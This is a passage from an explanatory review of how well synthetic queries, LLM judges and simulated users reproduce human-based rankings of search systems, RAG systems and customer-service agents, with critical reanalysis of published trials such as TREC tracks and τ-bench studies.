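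The reanalysis fits a *linear mixed-effects model*, which predicts a system's score on a query by adding up separate effects. It uses 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 82 queries, 35 systems and two judges (the assessors and GPT-4). With the terms that matter here, the result for NDCG is

NDCG = 0.412 + 0.059Q + 0.207J − 0.040QJ + 0.018JG + …

Q is 1 if GPT-4 wrote the query, J is 1 if GPT-4 marked the results, and G is 1 if the system is based on GPT. Otherwise they are 0. The dots stand for the type of system, the length and difficulty of the query, and several other terms.

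Using GPT-4 as the judge raises scores by 0.207, and using it to write the queries raises them by 0.059. When GPT-4 does both, the queries add only 0.019.

But the 0.059 applies equally to every system, so it can't change which one is ahead. A positive QG term would be evidence that GPT-4's queries favoured GPT-based systems, but the model has no QG term. It does include JG, the corresponding term for the judge, but the estimate of 0.018 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.254). When the metric is mean average precision, JG is 0.032 and significant, which means the judge favours GPT-based systems.

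The claim about queries therefore rests on scatter plots of each system's score on human queries against its score on GPT-4's queries. GPT-based systems tend to score higher on GPT-4's queries than on human ones, but that could be because GPT-4's queries are easier. Evidence of favour would be a larger gain for GPT-based systems than for other systems of similar strength. Craswell and colleagues plotted the same comparison and saw only a slight overestimate for GPT-based systems, which they didn't consider clear evidence of bias.

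Even the 0.059 estimate is uncertain. It compares GPT-4's queries with human and T5 queries combined, and the T5 queries were the hardest. The statistical model also adjusts for each system but not for each query. An unusually easy query raises all 70 of its scores, but the model treats those scores as independent. The published standard error is 0.013. Assuming the average scores of individual queries have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error for a comparison of 18 queries with 64 would be about 0.05, and an effect of 0.059 could easily be due to chance.

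### What 31 synthetic queries can show

The scores of the 35 systems ranged from 0.24 to 0.70, and 31 queries are enough to tell the good systems from the bad but not to separate the best two, which scored 0.699 and 0.690. If the difference between two systems has a standard deviation of 0.15 across queries, its average over 31 queries has a standard error of 0.027, three times the gap between these two. *NormasTCU* (2026), which presents a Brazilian test collection, cites a finding by the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees that even about 50 queries are generally too few for a stable comparison on a related metric.

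Some of the 43 reversals must therefore be due to chance, because two small samples of human queries would also produce different rankings for some pairs. The 2023 data set is also too small to rule out a modest bias towards GPT-based systems. It provides almost no evidence about differences between scenarios, since its 31 queries are spread over every subject, with at most a few for each.

*SynDL* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger collection, with 1,988 queries from five years of the track and 637,063 relevance marks by GPT-4. The queries include all 500 that GPT-4 and T5 generated in 2023. The top five systems of 2023 kept their order, and the team found no sign that GPT-based systems moved up. They also report a tau of 0.857 between GPT-4's marks and human ones for 37 systems on the 2019 queries. People wrote those queries, so this figure supports using GPT-4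 to judge relevance but is not evidence for using it to write queries.

The best system of 2023 scored 0.906 on *SynDL*, compared with 0.699 on the official test. The two tests differ in both their queries and their marks, but the increase is what the mixed-effects model would predict for a switch to a GPT-4 judge.

SynDL could provide a better test of favouritism. GPT-4 and T5 wrote their queries from the same 250 passages, so a researcher could check whether GPT-based systems have a larger lead on GPT-4's queries than on T5's. GPT-4 marked the results for both sets of queries, so any general leniency towards GPT-based systems would cancel out in the comparison.

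### How well two sets of human queries agree

TREC's 2025 *tip-of-the-tongue* track provides a larger comparison with human labels. The task is to identify something whose name the searcher has forgotten, such as a film. Each query has one correct answer, a Wikipedia page, so nobody has to mark the results. Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track*, compared 32 runs on three sets of queries:

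- 172 posts from a forum where people ask about forgotten films
- 150 descriptions by NIST assessors, who had looked at pictures of films, celebrities and landmarks and described those they recognised but couldn't name
- 300 descriptions that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o wrote from summaries of Wikipedia pages on 50 kinds of subject.

The synthetic queries had a tau of 0.847 with the forum posts and 0.737 with the assessors' descriptions, while tau between the two human sets was only 0.703. An evaluator who gets a tau of 0.75 for a synthetic test therefore can't assume that real queries from another source would have done better.

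The synthetic set had some advantages in this comparison. It was the largest, so its ranking contained the least random error, and the forum posts were all about films. One system scored zero and another nearly zero, so some pairs of systems were easy to rank with any set of queries.

Although the synthetic queries didn't always sound human, they produced a ranking similar to the one from human queries. One human assessor described an actor from "tv commercials for casinos maybe", while Llama's query about a type of cloud mentioned its "ethereal beauty, like delicate brushstrokes across the sky".

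### Differences between languages

*Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (2025) established the practice of validating synthetic tip-of-the-tongue queries by checking whether they produce the same ranking of search systems as forum posts do. In *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three Asian languages, using GPT-4o to generate the queries and 27 search systems per language. They tried eight combinations of prompt and source material for each language. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement with human queries.

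| | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.61 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Korean | 0.58 to 0.74 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Japanese | 0.44 to 0.55 | 0.78 to 0.95 |

The synthetic queries worked much less well in Japanese when measured by tau. The Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of their order, do not show this drop. One possible reason is that many systems had similar scores in Japanese, so small errors changed their order. He and colleagues trusted tau more because a few extreme systems can dominate a Pearson correlation. They also filled gaps in the human queries with machine translations from English, so the standard of comparison may vary between languages.

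Quality varied within Korean too. When GPT-4o worked from Korean Wikipedia, tau was 0.70 to 0.73 for subjects that also have an English page, but only 0.58 to 0.62 for those that don't. With local Wikipedia pages as the source, English instructions worked better than translated ones for Japanese but worse for Chinese, so generator settings tuned in one language may not suit another.

### Answer terms that leak into queries

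The TREC generators produce each query from a text that contains the answer, which a real searcher hasn't seen. If the shop's generator works from the returns policy, its query might use the term "return authorisation", where a customer would ask how to send back a kettle. The query then contains a term from the document that the system is supposed to find.

*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study used UQV100, a collection with 100 topics, each with a short description of someone's situation. In one, a friend has returned from Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak and is worried. Crowd workers had read only these descriptions and written 10,835 queries, such as "mad cow disease symptoms in humans".

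Eight language models wrote 77,004 queries for the same topics. One query was "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The team counted a term as *answer-side* if it was missing from the topic's description and all its human queries, was reasonably specific, and was prominent in the relevant documents.

The models received five prompts. Three contained only the description, and two also included material from relevant documents. The table also shows the search results with BM25. The last column gives *bpref*, a metric designed for collections in which many documents have no relevance judgment.

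| Who wrote the queries | Answer-side terms | Top-ten results with a mark | NDCG@10 | bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | none, by definition | 91% | 0.203 | 0.169 |
| Models told to add nothing to the description | 6.3% | 74% | 0.180 | 0.192 |
| Models with no special instruction | 6.8% | 59% | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| Models told to write as experts | 5.6% | 47% | 0.140 | 0.214 |
| Models shown excerpts from relevant documents | 8.0% | 57% | 0.178 | 0.238 |
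| Models shown key terms from relevant documents | 10.2% | 59% | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Showing the models the documents increased the leakage, but most of it occurred without them, presumably because the models had learned the terms in training. Telling the models to keep to the description reduced the share of queries with at least one answer-side term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Telling them to write as experts raised it to 41.5% because the queries were longer, even though a smaller share of the terms were answer-side.

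These rates are probably too high. Three people reviewed 220 of the flagged terms and judged that a typical searcher would have needed research to know 45.5% of them. Adding terms that a searcher might know from personal experience raises the share to 68.2%. If that sample is representative, the overall rate of 7.4% falls to about 3% to 5%.

Leakage also varied by topic, from none to 17.2% of terms. Topic accounted for about 67% of the variation, while the choice of prompt and model each accounted for less than 1%. Switching to another model would therefore do little to make leakage more even across topics.

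To see whether the leaked terms help a search system, Ma and colleagues deleted them from 14,755 queries. NDCG@10 fell by 0.066, more than when they deleted the same number of other words at random. Leaked terms make individual queries easier, but they explain less than 2% of the variation in scores. This part of the experiment tested only systems that match words, so it can't show whether leakage favors them over systems that use embeddings.

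Missing relevance judgments had a larger effect. The models' queries retrieved many documents that nobody had judged, and NDCG counts these as irrelevant. The models' queries look harder than the human ones under NDCG but easier under bpref. An evaluator who adds synthetic queries to an old test collection without judging the new results could therefore be wrong about which queries are harder.

Filtering after generation removed nearly all the leakage. The team chose among at least 455 candidates per topic and found a query without answer-side terms for 99 of the 100 topics. But identifying these terms requires relevance marks and dozens of human queries for each topic, and an evaluator who has those has little need for synthetic queries.

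### Systems that search and then answer

Many customer-service agents use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search component, the retriever, finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested whether synthetic questions can rank such systems. It used two public datasets and two from internal chatbots at the software company Pega. For each dataset, it compared about 100 human questions with 100 that GPT-4o had written from the documents.

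They first varied only the retriever, comparing four settings that returned one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum similarity. The rankings from human and synthetic questions mostly agreed. The average tau was 0.84 with BLEU, a metric that compares an answer's wording with a reference answer, and 0.67 with a metric based on embeddings. They then kept the retriever fixed and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The human and synthetic rankings of these models often differed, and some correlations were negative.

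The difference may be partly due to how easy the first comparison was. More passages generally led to better answers, so almost any sensible set of questions would produce a similar ranking of the settings. Four settings make only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. Van Elburg and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small for significance tests.

They suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, and that GPT-4o's style may have favoured the model itself, as in the self-bias experiments with other tasks. The reference answers can't fully explain the change in the models' order, because the order also changed on metrics that don't use them. The human side of the comparison isn't neutral either, because experts produced the answers in the two Pega datasets by editing ones that the company's chatbots had written. This may favour models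 that write like those chatbots.

All the systems did worse on human questions. One passage was usually enough to answer a synthetic question, while human questions often needed several. The two sets therefore produced almost unrelated rankings, even of the retriever settings, on *context precision* (average tau 0.08), which measures whether useful passages come first.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026), a study of a university chatbot in Warsaw, casts doubt on the good results for retrievers. It compared 1,851 questions generated by Google's Gemini Notebook with 322 that students submitted in a survey. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical student question was "Timetable?" The table shows how often the first five results included the right page for the 165 student questions that a page could answer.

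| Retriever | Synthetic questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and word matching, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Adding word matching raised the score by 4.7 points on synthetic questions and lowered it by 1.8 points on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inversion of the ranking, but 1.8 points is only three of the 165 questions. The results suggest that the advantage of word matching disappears with real students, so adding it would make the university wait longer for answers that are no better. The agent-search results are consistent with this, since a word-matching system there also did much better on synthetic requests than on human ones.

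Van Elburg and colleagues compared retriever settings that differed in how many passages they returned, and returning more passages should help with almost any question. The settings compared here differed in how they match a question to a page, and word matching depends on the question's wording. Synthetic questions may therefore be a better guide to choosing the number of passages than to choosing the matching method.

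The drop in scores occurred within six of the seven largest subject categories that both sets share, so the mix of subjects wasn't the main cause, and restoring each subject's real share wouldn't remove the drop. Part of it may come from the survey, since the 89 students who took part may have typed less than they would to a working chatbot.

A test that covers topics as often as real users ask about them can also be less informative about search quality. A quarter of the 165 student questions needed the academic calendar. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have found the right page for 54.5% of the questions, as often as the best retriever.

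No page could answer the other 157 student questions, because they were ambiguous or needed live or personal data. The right response would have been to ask for details, look elsewhere or pass the student to a person. Gemini Notebook wrote its questions from the pages, so every one had an answer there, and the synthetic test couldn't measure whether the chatbot holds back from answering questions the pages don't cover.

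## Agent tests with simulated users and with people

A customer-service agent, unlike a search system, asks for an order number, proposes an exchange and waits for the customer to agree. A simulated customer that answers differently from a person can therefore change the result at any turn. To measure this effect, researchers keep the agent and the tasks fixed and replace the simulated customer with a person. Two teams did this in 2026 with tasks from τ-bench, where a program scores each conversation by a fixed rule.

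Seshadri and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the simulator. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and had each simulator play the customer three times in each of the 115 retail tasks.

| Simulator | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

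The same agent scored 8.9 points higher with one simulator than with another. The difference is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance, although it is the largest difference among six possible comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 may play a customer more competently, or it may have been trained on the tasks. Either way, the household-goods shop shouldn't compare agent X's score with a published score for agent Y from a different simulator.

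### Calibration error on 18 retail tasks

For the trial with people, the team chose 18 of the retail tasks and removed names and personality traits from the instructions. About 220 people in the United States and about 40 each in India, Kenya and Nigeria took part. Each person played the customer in four tasks, typing to the GPT-4o agent in a chat window.

The team had already sorted the tasks by difficulty. GPT-4o had played both agent and customer five times in each task, which gives six possible success rates from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. The 18 tasks include three from each level. The *calibration error* is then

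ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The vertical bars remove the sign, so an overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another.

On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants, so the simulator underestimated its success. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants, so the simulator overestimated its success by 21 points. Across all six levels of success with the simulator, the calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points.

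Overall, the agent's success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with US participants and 50% in simulation. The 50% follows from choosing three tasks at every difficulty level. If each level had about the same number of conversations, these figures imply that the agent did noticeably better with people only at the hardest level.

### How the sorting inflates the error

An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so a task with 0 successes in five runs isn't necessarily impossible. If the team reran the bottom-level tasks with the same simulator, some attempts would succeed, and the level would look easier. The top level would look harder for the same reason. The calibration error would therefore be above zero even if people behaved exactly like the simulator.

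A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (k + 1) / 7:

| Successes in five runs | Rate used for the simulator | Expected rate on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
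| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The last two columns differ by 8.6 points on average. The three tasks at a level may also happen to be unusually easy or hard for that level, which raises the expected calibration error for identical users to about 11 points. The expected error is about 10 points if the spread of success rates matches GPT-4o's original τ-bench results (61% for one attempt, 25% for eight in a row).

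The sorting could therefore account for much of the 15.1, but probably not all of it. The success rate on the hardest tasks is 30.8%, about twice the predicted rate, and the rate at the 60% level is 39.0%, far below the predicted 57%. With only three tasks per level, though, one unusual task can account for much of either difference.

Seshadri and colleagues don't account for this effect, and they don't report a second set of runs with the same prompt. They did rerun the 18 tasks after telling the simulator to be less polite. Eleven tasks moved to a different level, which the team took as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But under the even-spread assumption, about 11 would have moved anyway. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three successes in 90 runs.

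The team's attempts to improve the simulator had mixed results. Making it less polite lowered the calibration error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical name and home city from each country lowered the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Changes of this size could also be mostly noise, because the team re-sorted the tasks each time.

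### Differences between groups of users

The sorting problem matters less when comparing groups of people, because every group faced the same 18 tasks and the same simulated scores.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
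| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The clearest result of the trial is the 11.2-point gap between US speakers of Standard American English and US speakers of African American Vernacular English. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap was 8 points among people aged 18 to 34 and 19 points among those over 55, although the older group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

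Dialect may not be the cause of the difference in results, because the team kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The trial therefore can't separate dialect from anything else that differs between these groups. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with the Black speakers and 25.2% of those with the White speakers. Either the agent or the participant could have introduced the wrong details.

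The simulator's overall score nearly matched the one for speakers of Standard American English, at 50% against 50.6%. Their calibration error of 11.7 is also close to what the sorting alone would produce, so the simulator may have represented this group quite well. The larger calibration error for the other US group mostly reflects its lower success rate, since the simulator gives one score for everybody. A shop whose customers resemble that group would overestimate its agent's success rate by about 10 points if it relied on the simulator.

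### A trial with 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which used all 165 τ-bench tasks, retail and airline, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. A total of 451 US residents played the customers, in three separate batches that each covered every task. The team then ran 31 language models as simulators on the same tasks.

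The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It scored lower with the four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' poor grasp of the instructions. A score near 63.6% therefore doesn't prove that a simulator behaves realistically, because making the agent's work too easy raises the score and failing to follow the script lowers it.

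The team compared the simulators' behaviour with people's in four areas:

- **Communication style.** People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%.
- **Information.** Simulators often supplied details before the agent asked. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, included an average of 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, and people 2.6.
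- **Clarification.** GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%, but sounded certain in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.
- **Reaction to errors.** GPT-4o proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%. People were more likely to complain or accuse.

The last comparison is the weakest because the team counted certain words and phrases in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

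One retail task shows how these habits can help an agent. The customer wants to return an air purifier but doesn't know the order number. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, after an authentication error, a user ID. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, added that it didn't have the order number, and later confirmed the order, the item and the refund method in one message. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

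### Resemblance and accurate scores

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they calculate a similarity score from the model's rate M and the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's rate of very short messages, for example, gets 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7. Averaging the similarities within each area gives four scores, D1 to D4. The index is

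(D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

where ECE is the calibration error as a fraction and Eval measures how closely the model's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, at 76.0. Comparing the batches of people with one another gave 92.7.

Only one of the six parts of this index concerns the agent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as between two groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because it didn't write like a customer. GPT-3.5-turbo had a slightly higher index, 62.1, but a calibration error of 33.9 points. A shop that wants an accurate success rate would do better to simulate its customers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite its lower index.

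Telling a simulator to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, the team prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
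| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error, in points | | 18 | 29 |
| Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less likely to give all its information at once, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and its calibration error rose by 11 points. The test covered only one prompt for one model on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt may exist. Still, a developer can't assume that making a simulator sound more human will make the agent's score more accurate.

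### Why one trial found errors in both directions

In both trials, simulated customers were more polite than people, and the agent did worse on average with people. In Seshadri and colleagues' trial, simulated users included a polite expression in 39.2% of their messages, and people did so in 19.9%. But message length hardly differed in that trial, at 13.4 words for the simulator and about 12 for people, so not every simulator writes overly long messages.

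Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, whereas Zhou and colleagues emphasise overestimates. Part of the explanation is that Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's score over five simulated runs. When the simulated score is 0%, any error must be an underestimate, and when it is 100%, any error must be an overestimate, so errors in both directions are almost guaranteed. Zhou and colleagues report the direction of the error for the overall success rate, where opposite errors at different difficulty levels could cancel out.

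The larger trial also sorts tasks better. It rates each task by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs can't put a task in the bottom level. Comparing batches of people with one another gave a baseline calibration error of 8.1 points. When the 31 simulators were compared with people, the median error was 12.3 points, about 4 points higher.

### Participants were playing a part

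In both trials, the people were acting out written instructions, with no real purchase to return and no money at stake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They found the user alone at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some participants had presumably misread the instructions or forgotten part of them. A real customer is less likely to forget what she wants. If she never asks for a refund total, she may not need one, but τ-bench would still count the missing total as a failure.

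Success with real customers could therefore be higher than success with these participants. It could also be lower, since real customers may be angry, distracted or unsure what they want, while each participant was given a full description of the goal. Zhou and colleagues reduced careless role-playing by having GPT-5 reject conversations in which the participant hadn't followed the instruction or had answered the survey thoughtlessly. But GPT-5 also rejected six of 40 conversations that one author had judged acceptable, so the filter may have removed some normal but untidy human behaviour.

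The participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored as failures, and judged a third of the conversations it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A participant can't see whether a refund went to the right card, so the program may be right in many of these cases. Still, the 63.6% doesn't measure the share of customers who would leave satisfied.

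### Tutoring, writing and shopping

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) gave people more freedom in *SimulatorArena*. The study collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine language models, which either tutored the workers on a mathematics problem or helped them write a document. The workers chose the problem or topic themselves and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

For each of these, GPT-4o then played the user in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a GPT-4o judge rated the result. One version of the simulator received little more than the task. Another also received a profile of the original user that a language model had extracted from the human conversation. The profile covered traits such as message length and how often the user asked for explanations. The table shows the Spearman correlations with human ratings.

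| | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 groups, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 27 groups, with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants, without a profile | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Nine assistants, with a profile | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the second row, where each group combines one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document. Someone choosing an assistant needs the last two rows, which rank the nine assistants themselves. Both versions reproduced the human ranking well in tutoring, but neither did in document writing.

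The spread of the human ratings explains much of this difference. In tutoring, the assistants' averages ranged from 5.6 to 8.4. In document writing, seven of the nine averaged between 8.45 and 8.82 over 51 conversations each, so another group of people would probably have ranked them differently. Because that ranking was largely chance, the weak correlation in the last column is little evidence that the simulator would fail where assistants really differ.

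The benefit of the profiles is also uncertain. A user with a poor tutor may have complained a lot or asked for many explanations, and the profile would record this as a trait of the user. The simulator then repeats that behaviour with the same tutor, which could raise the correlation without making the simulator a better test of a new tutor.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate individual shoppers. They asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for items such as a monitor and a wedding outfit. They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a description of each person's background, habits and personality and had it repeat the two tasks. The simulated shoppers sent about as many messages per session as the people did (2.1 versus 1.9), but they chose the same product as their human counterparts in only 1.3% of cases. They also clicked on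 more recommendations and asked more follow-up questions.

Sun and colleagues also report close agreement on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. But every person found something to buy, and the twins did so in 76 of 80 sessions. A simulator that always bought something would have scored at least as well, so this score doesn't show that a twin can predict when its human counterpart would buy nothing. The twins rarely complained, whereas one participant was frustrated when Rufus offered clothes for the wrong gender. An evaluator who relied on the twins' comments could miss such a fault.

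### Does the ranking of agents survive?

The two τ-bench trials and the shopping trial each tested only one agent with people, so none of them can show whether simulation ranks agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users, to check whether the ranking of the simulators stayed the same. Simulation could still favour an agent that needs cooperative customers over one that copes well with terse ones.

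SimulatorArena did compare several assistants using human users, but the assistants only held conversations, without carrying out tasks in a database, and the comparison used ratings of those conversations. Such ratings can differ widely from task success. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people read and rated 150 simulated conversations from τ²-bench. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the raters found satisfactory, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample.

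Bodhwani and colleagues also ranked 25 agent configurations. A language-model judge's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by task success, and 0.93 when a different model played the customer. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Both rankings come from the same simulated conversations, and people only read the transcripts, so a simulator biased towards one agent could distort both rankings without lowering the correlation.

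The most direct test uses sessions in which people were doing their own work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ranked nine agents that build things such as web apps, games and designs. For the human ranking, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label users' reactions in about 1,000 logged sessions per agent. An agent gained a point when the user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost one when the user corrected or rejected something. The team then divided the total by the number of reactions. For the simulated rankings, six simulators replayed 351 other sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the simulators' reactions too.

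The best simulator, which followed the SimulatorArena method, had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the human ranking of nine agents, meaning it reversed six of the 36 pairs. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 had a tau of 0.44, or ten reversed pairs, while a random order would reverse about 18. The simulators therefore preserved a good part of the ranking, but a buyer couldn't rely on them to compare two similar agents. With so few agents, the difference between six and ten reversals is weak evidence that one simulator is better.

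This test counts the end of a session in the agent's favour, even when the user gave up in frustration. The human ranking came from different tasks than the simulated ones, so some of the reversals may be due to the tasks rather than the simulators. Errors by the labelling model could also affect both rankings in the same way and make them agree more than they should.

As in the τ-bench trial, the simulators that behaved most like people weren't always the most useful. On a scale of 0 to 100, the simulator from τ²-bench scored 82 for matching the general behaviour of real users but only 33 for ranking agents. The SimulatorArena method scored 79 for behaviour and 57 for ranking. One pair of replays suggests a reason. In both, the user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, and the other supplied only prompts for making the images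 elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". When a simulated user is this easy to please, a weak agent scores nearly as well as a good one, and small random differences can decide the ranking.

No trial has yet had people and simulators run the same tasks with several tool-using agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop's two agents have true success rates of 70% and 60%, so a trial would need about 350 human conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dou and colleagues report a cost of roughly $6 per conversation, which would bring the total to about $4,200.

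## Synthetic benchmarks compared with established ones

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often check a synthetic test against an older benchmark instead, by running the same agents on both and comparing the results. If the household-goods shop's 500 generated messages rank a group of agents in the same order as τ-bench, the shop could have used either test to choose between them. But this agreement wouldn't show how the agents would do with the shop's customers, because nobody has established that τ-bench ranks agents as real customers would.

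Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They point out that few benchmarks, if any, have passed a formal check that they measure what they are supposed to, so developers can only compare a new test with an old one that may itself be flawed. High correlations between benchmarks can also mislead. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability, presumably because a strong model does well on both. Benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same ability.

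Still, scores on a new test don't automatically correlate with scores on an agent benchmark. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' scores on general tests such as MMLU with their scores on agent tests, including the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The correlations were weak, and most were negative.

### IntellAgent's policy graph

In *IntellAgent*, Levi and Kadar (2025) generated 1,000 tasks for each of τ-bench's two domains. GPT-4o first lists the company policies in the agent's instructions and rates the difficulty of each. It also rates, from 1 to 10, how likely each pair of policies is to come up in the same conversation. The policies form the points of a graph, and the likelihood ratings are the weights of the lines between them.

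To start a task, a program picks a total difficulty and a first policy at random. It then walks from policy to policy along the lines of the graph, preferring those with high weights:

P(next policy is h, given g) = weight of line g–h / total weight of all lines from g

The walk ends when the combined difficulty of the policies reaches the chosen total. GPT-4o then writes a scenario that involves all of them and fills a database to match. One walk combined two policies: verifying identity before changing an address, and refusing requests about other customers. In the resulting task, a customer asks to change her address and then asks for details of her spouse's order.

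The weights are GPT-4o's estimates, and the program gives every policy the same chance of being picked first. The mix of tasks therefore doesn't reflect any real group of customers. Levi and Kadar suggest deriving the weights from real conversations.

They tested six models as agents:

| Agent | τ-bench airline | IntellAgent airline | τ-bench retail | IntellAgent retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
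| GPT-4o | 44% | 70% | 51% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 63% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 55% | 46% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28% | 53% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21% | 40% | 31% | 48% |

The reported Pearson correlations between IntellAgent and τ-bench scores are 0.98 for airline tasks and 0.92 for retail tasks. The rankings also agree well, with one reversed pair and one new tie among 30 pairs. However, agents scored an average of 25 points higher on IntellAgent's airline tasks than on τ-bench's, and 13 points higher on its retail tasks. The gaps between agents also differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 18 points on τ-bench's retail tasks but by only 3 on IntellAgent's, which could matter to a shop deciding whether to pay more for the better agent.

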